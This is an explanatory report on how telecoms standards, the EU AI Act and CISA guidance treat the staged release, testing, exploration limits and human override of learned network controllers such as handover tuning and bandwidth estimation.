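Releasing a learned controller in stages is mostly good engineering practice rather than a legal duty. Some of the steps appear in telecoms standards, the EU's AI Act and voluntary government guidance. A standard binds an operator only when a contract, a licence or a regulator requires it. The AI Act is law, but its main duties cover only "high-risk" systems and don't start until 2 December 2027.

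### O-RAN: offline training first

The O-RAN Alliance has a workflow for machine learning in radio networks. *AI/ ML workflow and use case in O-RAN*, a set of notes on that workflow, lists among its general principles that there will always be offline training, even for reinforcement learning, and that a model needs training and testing before deployment. The notes describe online training as learning while the model runs in the network, so training in a simulator presumably counts as offline.

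These principles rule out starting a policy's training on live users with random weights, but they allow live learning later. Neither sets a minimum test score, so a policy trained on one quiet cell and tested on the same cell a day later would comply.

Helson and colleagues note that the workflow separates data collection, data preparation and training, which gives an engineer a natural point to audit the records. But the general workflow needed additions for reinforcement learning. In 2022, Vilà, Pérez-Romero and Sallent argued that researchers had paid too little attention to how such controllers should be trained, and proposed extra functions, including a way to specify the training data.

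### 3GPP: what the software must be able to do

3GPP's specification TS 28.105, published as ETSI's *5G; Management and orchestration; Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) management* (2025), covers the management of learned models in 5G networks. It lists handover tuning as a use of reinforcement learning, so it applies to the handover controller. It doesn't apply to the bandwidth estimator, which runs in an application on the user's device.

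The specification divides a model's life into training, testing, emulation, deployment and inference (running the trained model to get decisions). Testing uses data kept out of training, and a model that fails goes back for retraining. Emulation is optional, so an operator can deploy a model on the live network after testing it only on that held-out data.

TS 28.105 describes two modes of reinforcement learning. In online mode, the policy learns directly from the live network, testing and emulation may not happen as separate steps, and new versions may enter service without an outside trigger. The current release doesn't support this mode. This is consistent with 3GPP's general description of the 5G radio network, in which a model must be trained, validated and tested before deployment.

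In offline mode, the policy learns from data collected beforehand, which can include the results of its own earlier actions. "Offline" here is therefore broader than learning from an old controller's records. A policy could apparently explore on live cells for a week, retrain on the results and repeat, all in offline mode.

The passage on exploration comes closest to the safeguards in a staged release. It calls for a controlled range of settings within which the learner may act, and for fallback actions if the learner behaves unexpectedly, such as switching to a controller that doesn't use reinforcement learning, returning to the last time step or ending the process. An operator that prefers training on the live network can specify a lower bound on performance, an acceptable range or a maximum rate of deterioration. The operator has to choose the limits, which for the handover controller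 might be at most 2% failed handovers and offsets between −2 and +2 dB.

3GPP reserves "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. The passage on exploration uses "needs to", which is neither. Elsewhere, TS 28.105 does use "shall", but mostly for what the management software must let an operator do:

- start, suspend and resume training
- set the performance thresholds that trigger retraining
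- find out the conditions under which each model was trained
- request a confidence score for a decision

These controls could help an engineer discover, for example, that a model was trained for city users moving at up to 30 km/h and avoid using it on a motorway. But even if the software offers all these controls, the operator can leave them unused or set the retraining threshold so low that it never triggers.

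### ITU-T and TM Forum: sandboxes and autonomy levels

Recommendation Y.3172 (2019) from the ITU-T, the standards arm of the UN's telecoms agency, describes a machine-learning sandbox, an isolated environment where an operator trains, tests and evaluates models before using them on the live network. The sandbox can use data from simulated networks, live ones or both. With a simulated network, it can show how conditions respond to the policy's actions, which shadow mode can't, but only as accurately as the simulator allows. ITU-T Recommendations are voluntary unless a country writes them into law.

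TM Forum, an industry association, grades networks from Level 0, where people do everything, to Level 5, full autonomy. At Level 2, software carries out actions while people analyse problems and make decisions. At Level 3, people and software share the analysis and decisions. At Level 4, which is Verizon's target, software takes over both. Because the levels don't measure performance, giving full control to an untested handover policy would raise a network's apparent autonomy as much as giving it to a good one.

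In late 2026, TM Forum turned to this gap. *Autonomous networks are one thing* (Pearce, 2026) reports that it wants to "turn trust into proof". The concern is whether an operator can prove what an AI agent did, why, and whether it stayed within its limits. An operator with 1,000 cells can easily log what its handover policy did and whether each offset stayed within limits. Keeping such a log is harder for a bandwidth estimator, which makes 30 billion decisions over a million half-hour calls. Proving why either controller acted as it did is harder still.

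### Is a network controller high-risk under the AI Act?

The AI Act's high-risk list includes AI systems intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. A network controller is on this list only if it is used in one of these settings and is intended as a safety component there.

The infrastructure condition is the easier one. For digital infrastructure, the Act relies on a list in the EU directive on the resilience of critical entities, which includes public communications networks, publicly available communications services, cloud services and data centres. A mobile network is clearly on the list. EU telecoms law also treats many internet calling services as communications services, so a video-calling company can't assume it is off the list.

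The component's role is harder to settle. The Act's 2024 text defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. Tuning handovers isn't a safety function, but a bad offset can cut off an emergency call. If a faulty policy drops 5% of 600 handovers every half hour at one boundary, it drops 1,440 connections a day. If one in 1,000 of those is an emergency call, the fault cuts off one or two emergency calls a day. The definition doesn't specify how likely or how direct the danger must be.

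The Act's introductory recitals support a narrower reading. They describe safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, people or property, but that the infrastructure doesn't need in order to function. Their examples are water-pressure monitoring and fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centres, and a handover controller resembles neither. Recitals help courts interpret a law but can't override its articles, so the question remains open.

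| System | Listed infrastructure? | Safety component? |
|---|---|---|
| Handover controller | Yes | Unclear; its purpose is service quality, but a failure can cut off emergency calls |
| Bandwidth estimator for video calls | Probably, if the service is open to the public | Unlikely; a failure mostly spoils picture and sound |
| Cooling controller in a commercial data centre | Yes | Unclear; its purpose is saving energy, but a failure could overheat equipment |
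| Learned monitor that protects emergency calls | Yes | Probably |

Under the last row, a learned safety monitor could be high-risk even if the policy it supervises is not. A monitor made only of rules engineers wrote by hand would probably not count as AI under the Act.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation on 19 May, may narrow the uncertainty. The law firm ADVANT Nctm notes that they aren't legally binding. According to another firm, Addleshaw Goddard, the guidelines separate safety functions from optimisation and quality control, which would favour treating handover tuning as ordinary optimisation. But the firm mentions this distinction before it discusses infrastructure, so the distinction may not apply there.

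Addleshaw Goddard also reports that human involvement doesn't change a system's classification. An operator therefore couldn't avoid the high-risk category just by having engineers approve each offset. The Act makes an exception for listed systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. A policy that sets offsets itself would be unlikely to qualify.

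The Act's high-risk rules apply to AI in critical infrastructure from 2 December 2027, as ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* confirms. The 2026 Omnibus postponed this date from 2 August 2026. For AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. This later date could apply to a controller inside a base station, because EU radio-equipment law is one of the product laws involved, but only if the controller is a safety component and the equipment needs an outside assessment.

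A controller outside the high-risk category is still subject to other laws. EU telecoms rules, for example, require providers of voice services to take all necessary measures to ensure uninterrupted access to emergency services.

### What the Act requires of a high-risk controller

Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. An operator that buys a controller is usually a deployer, which must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it runs. An operator that builds its own controller, or substantially modifies a purchased one, takes on the provider's duties.

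The Act requires the provider to test the system before it enters service, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance. This matches the earlier advice to fix the margin and the calculation before seeing the results. The thresholds must suit the system's purpose, but the Act doesn't specify values.

Under Article 60, a provider can test a listed high-risk system in real conditions before release if the authorities approve a plan, participants give informed consent, and staff can reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The test can last up to six months and be extended once by up to six more. These rules seem designed for trials like OnRL's, which recruited 151 users. A canary release covering 1% of a million daily calls would involve 10,000 calls a day, and asking every caller for consent would be impractical. A live test that doesn't meet the Article 60 conditions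 counts as putting the system into service, so the provider would have to complete the other high-risk duties before the canary began.

Human oversight must suit the system's risks and autonomy. The people responsible must be able to override the controller or stop it in a safe state. For a bandwidth estimator, that could mean switching the whole service back to the incumbent estimator. For handover, it might mean restoring the default offset at every cell boundary.

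Article 15 requires providers of systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. A learned controller can create such a loop when it retrains on records of its own decisions. Including a few randomised choices in those records would help, but the Act does not require or limit such exploration.

A substantial modification normally requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. But a system that continues to learn doesn't need a new assessment for changes that the provider determined beforehand and documented in the original assessment. For infrastructure, providers carry out the assessment themselves.

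Suppose the provider of a handover controller documents a plan to retrain it monthly with the same inputs and reward, keep offsets between −6 and +6 dB, and require each version to pass a fixed set of tests. A new version that passes would probably count as a predetermined change. Widening the range to ±8 dB would probably not count if it affected compliance. Continuous learning is harder to classify because the provider can fix the limits beforehand but not the weights or the resulting behaviour. The wording covers predetermined changes to the system "and its performance", and it is unclear whether a promise to stay within limits is specific enough.

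### Government advice on industrial control

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, dated 3 December 2025, is joint guidance from nine agencies in seven countries, led by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Operational technology means programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment and processes. Data-centre cooling clearly qualifies, since the guidance includes building management as an example. A handover offset is a borderline case, and a video-call estimator falls outside the definition.

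Under the testing guidance, an operator should test first on dedicated test infrastructure, then on more realistic equipment outside production, and only then on the production system. This order is close to that of a staged release, but the guidance doesn't specify how much testing is sufficient or how far to expand at each stage.

CISA and its partners advise operators to limit active control by AI without a person in the loop, and warn that problems can escalate before anyone notices. Where AI changes control logic directly, they suggest safety thresholds or other points at which a person can intervene. Human intervention is more practical for a cooling system that decides every five minutes than for a fast controller such as a bandwidth estimator. For fast controllers, a person can approve the permitted range of actions and the conditions for shutdown, but not each action individually.

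The failsafe advice is easier to apply to networks. Operators should set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, keep a way to bypass or replace the AI, and include its failures in their incident plans. Staff should also keep their manual skills. The Rogers and Amazon outages show why such plans matter.

Some of the other advice is hard to apply to a live controller. CISA and its partners prefer designs that send data out of the industrial network without giving the AI lasting access back in. That works for their main example, a system that predicts when a generator will need maintenance. But a controller hosted in the cloud has to send commands back, so an operator would need to restrict that connection and check each command locally, as Google does with its cooling system.

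### Which steps are required, and who sets the numbers

| Step | Strongest provision | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Offline training before live use | O-RAN's workflow | A standard; binding only through contracts or regulation |
| Testing before service | AI Act | Law from 2 December 2027, for high-risk systems |
| Emulation or other tests off the live network | CISA's guidance; optional in TS 28.105 | Advice |
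| Shadow mode | None of these provisions | The operator's choice |
| Canary release and gradual expansion | None as a required sequence; the AI Act restricts live tests before release | The operator's choice, within those restrictions |
| Limits on exploration, with a fallback | TS 28.105 | Descriptive text in a standard; the operator sets the limits |
| Human override and a safe stop | AI Act | Law from 2 December 2027, for high-risk systems |

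None of these provisions sets a maximum exploration rate or a number of successful calls required before a controller is given more authority. A single figure would not suit every controller, because a random choice that lasts half an hour carries different risks from one that lasts 60 milliseconds. But a provider or operator that sets its own figures can easily choose weak ones.

Suppose a provider decides that a handover controller passes if the 95% upper bound on failed handovers is no more than 2%. If 1.6% fail in the test, about 2,700 independent handovers are enough to pass. One busy boundary with 600 handovers every half hour would produce them in two and a quarter hours. The test would use a predefined metric, probability and threshold, but it wouldn't cover a rush hour or any other boundary. A regulator could object that such a test doesn't suit the controller's purpose, but the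 Act contains no number to support that objection.
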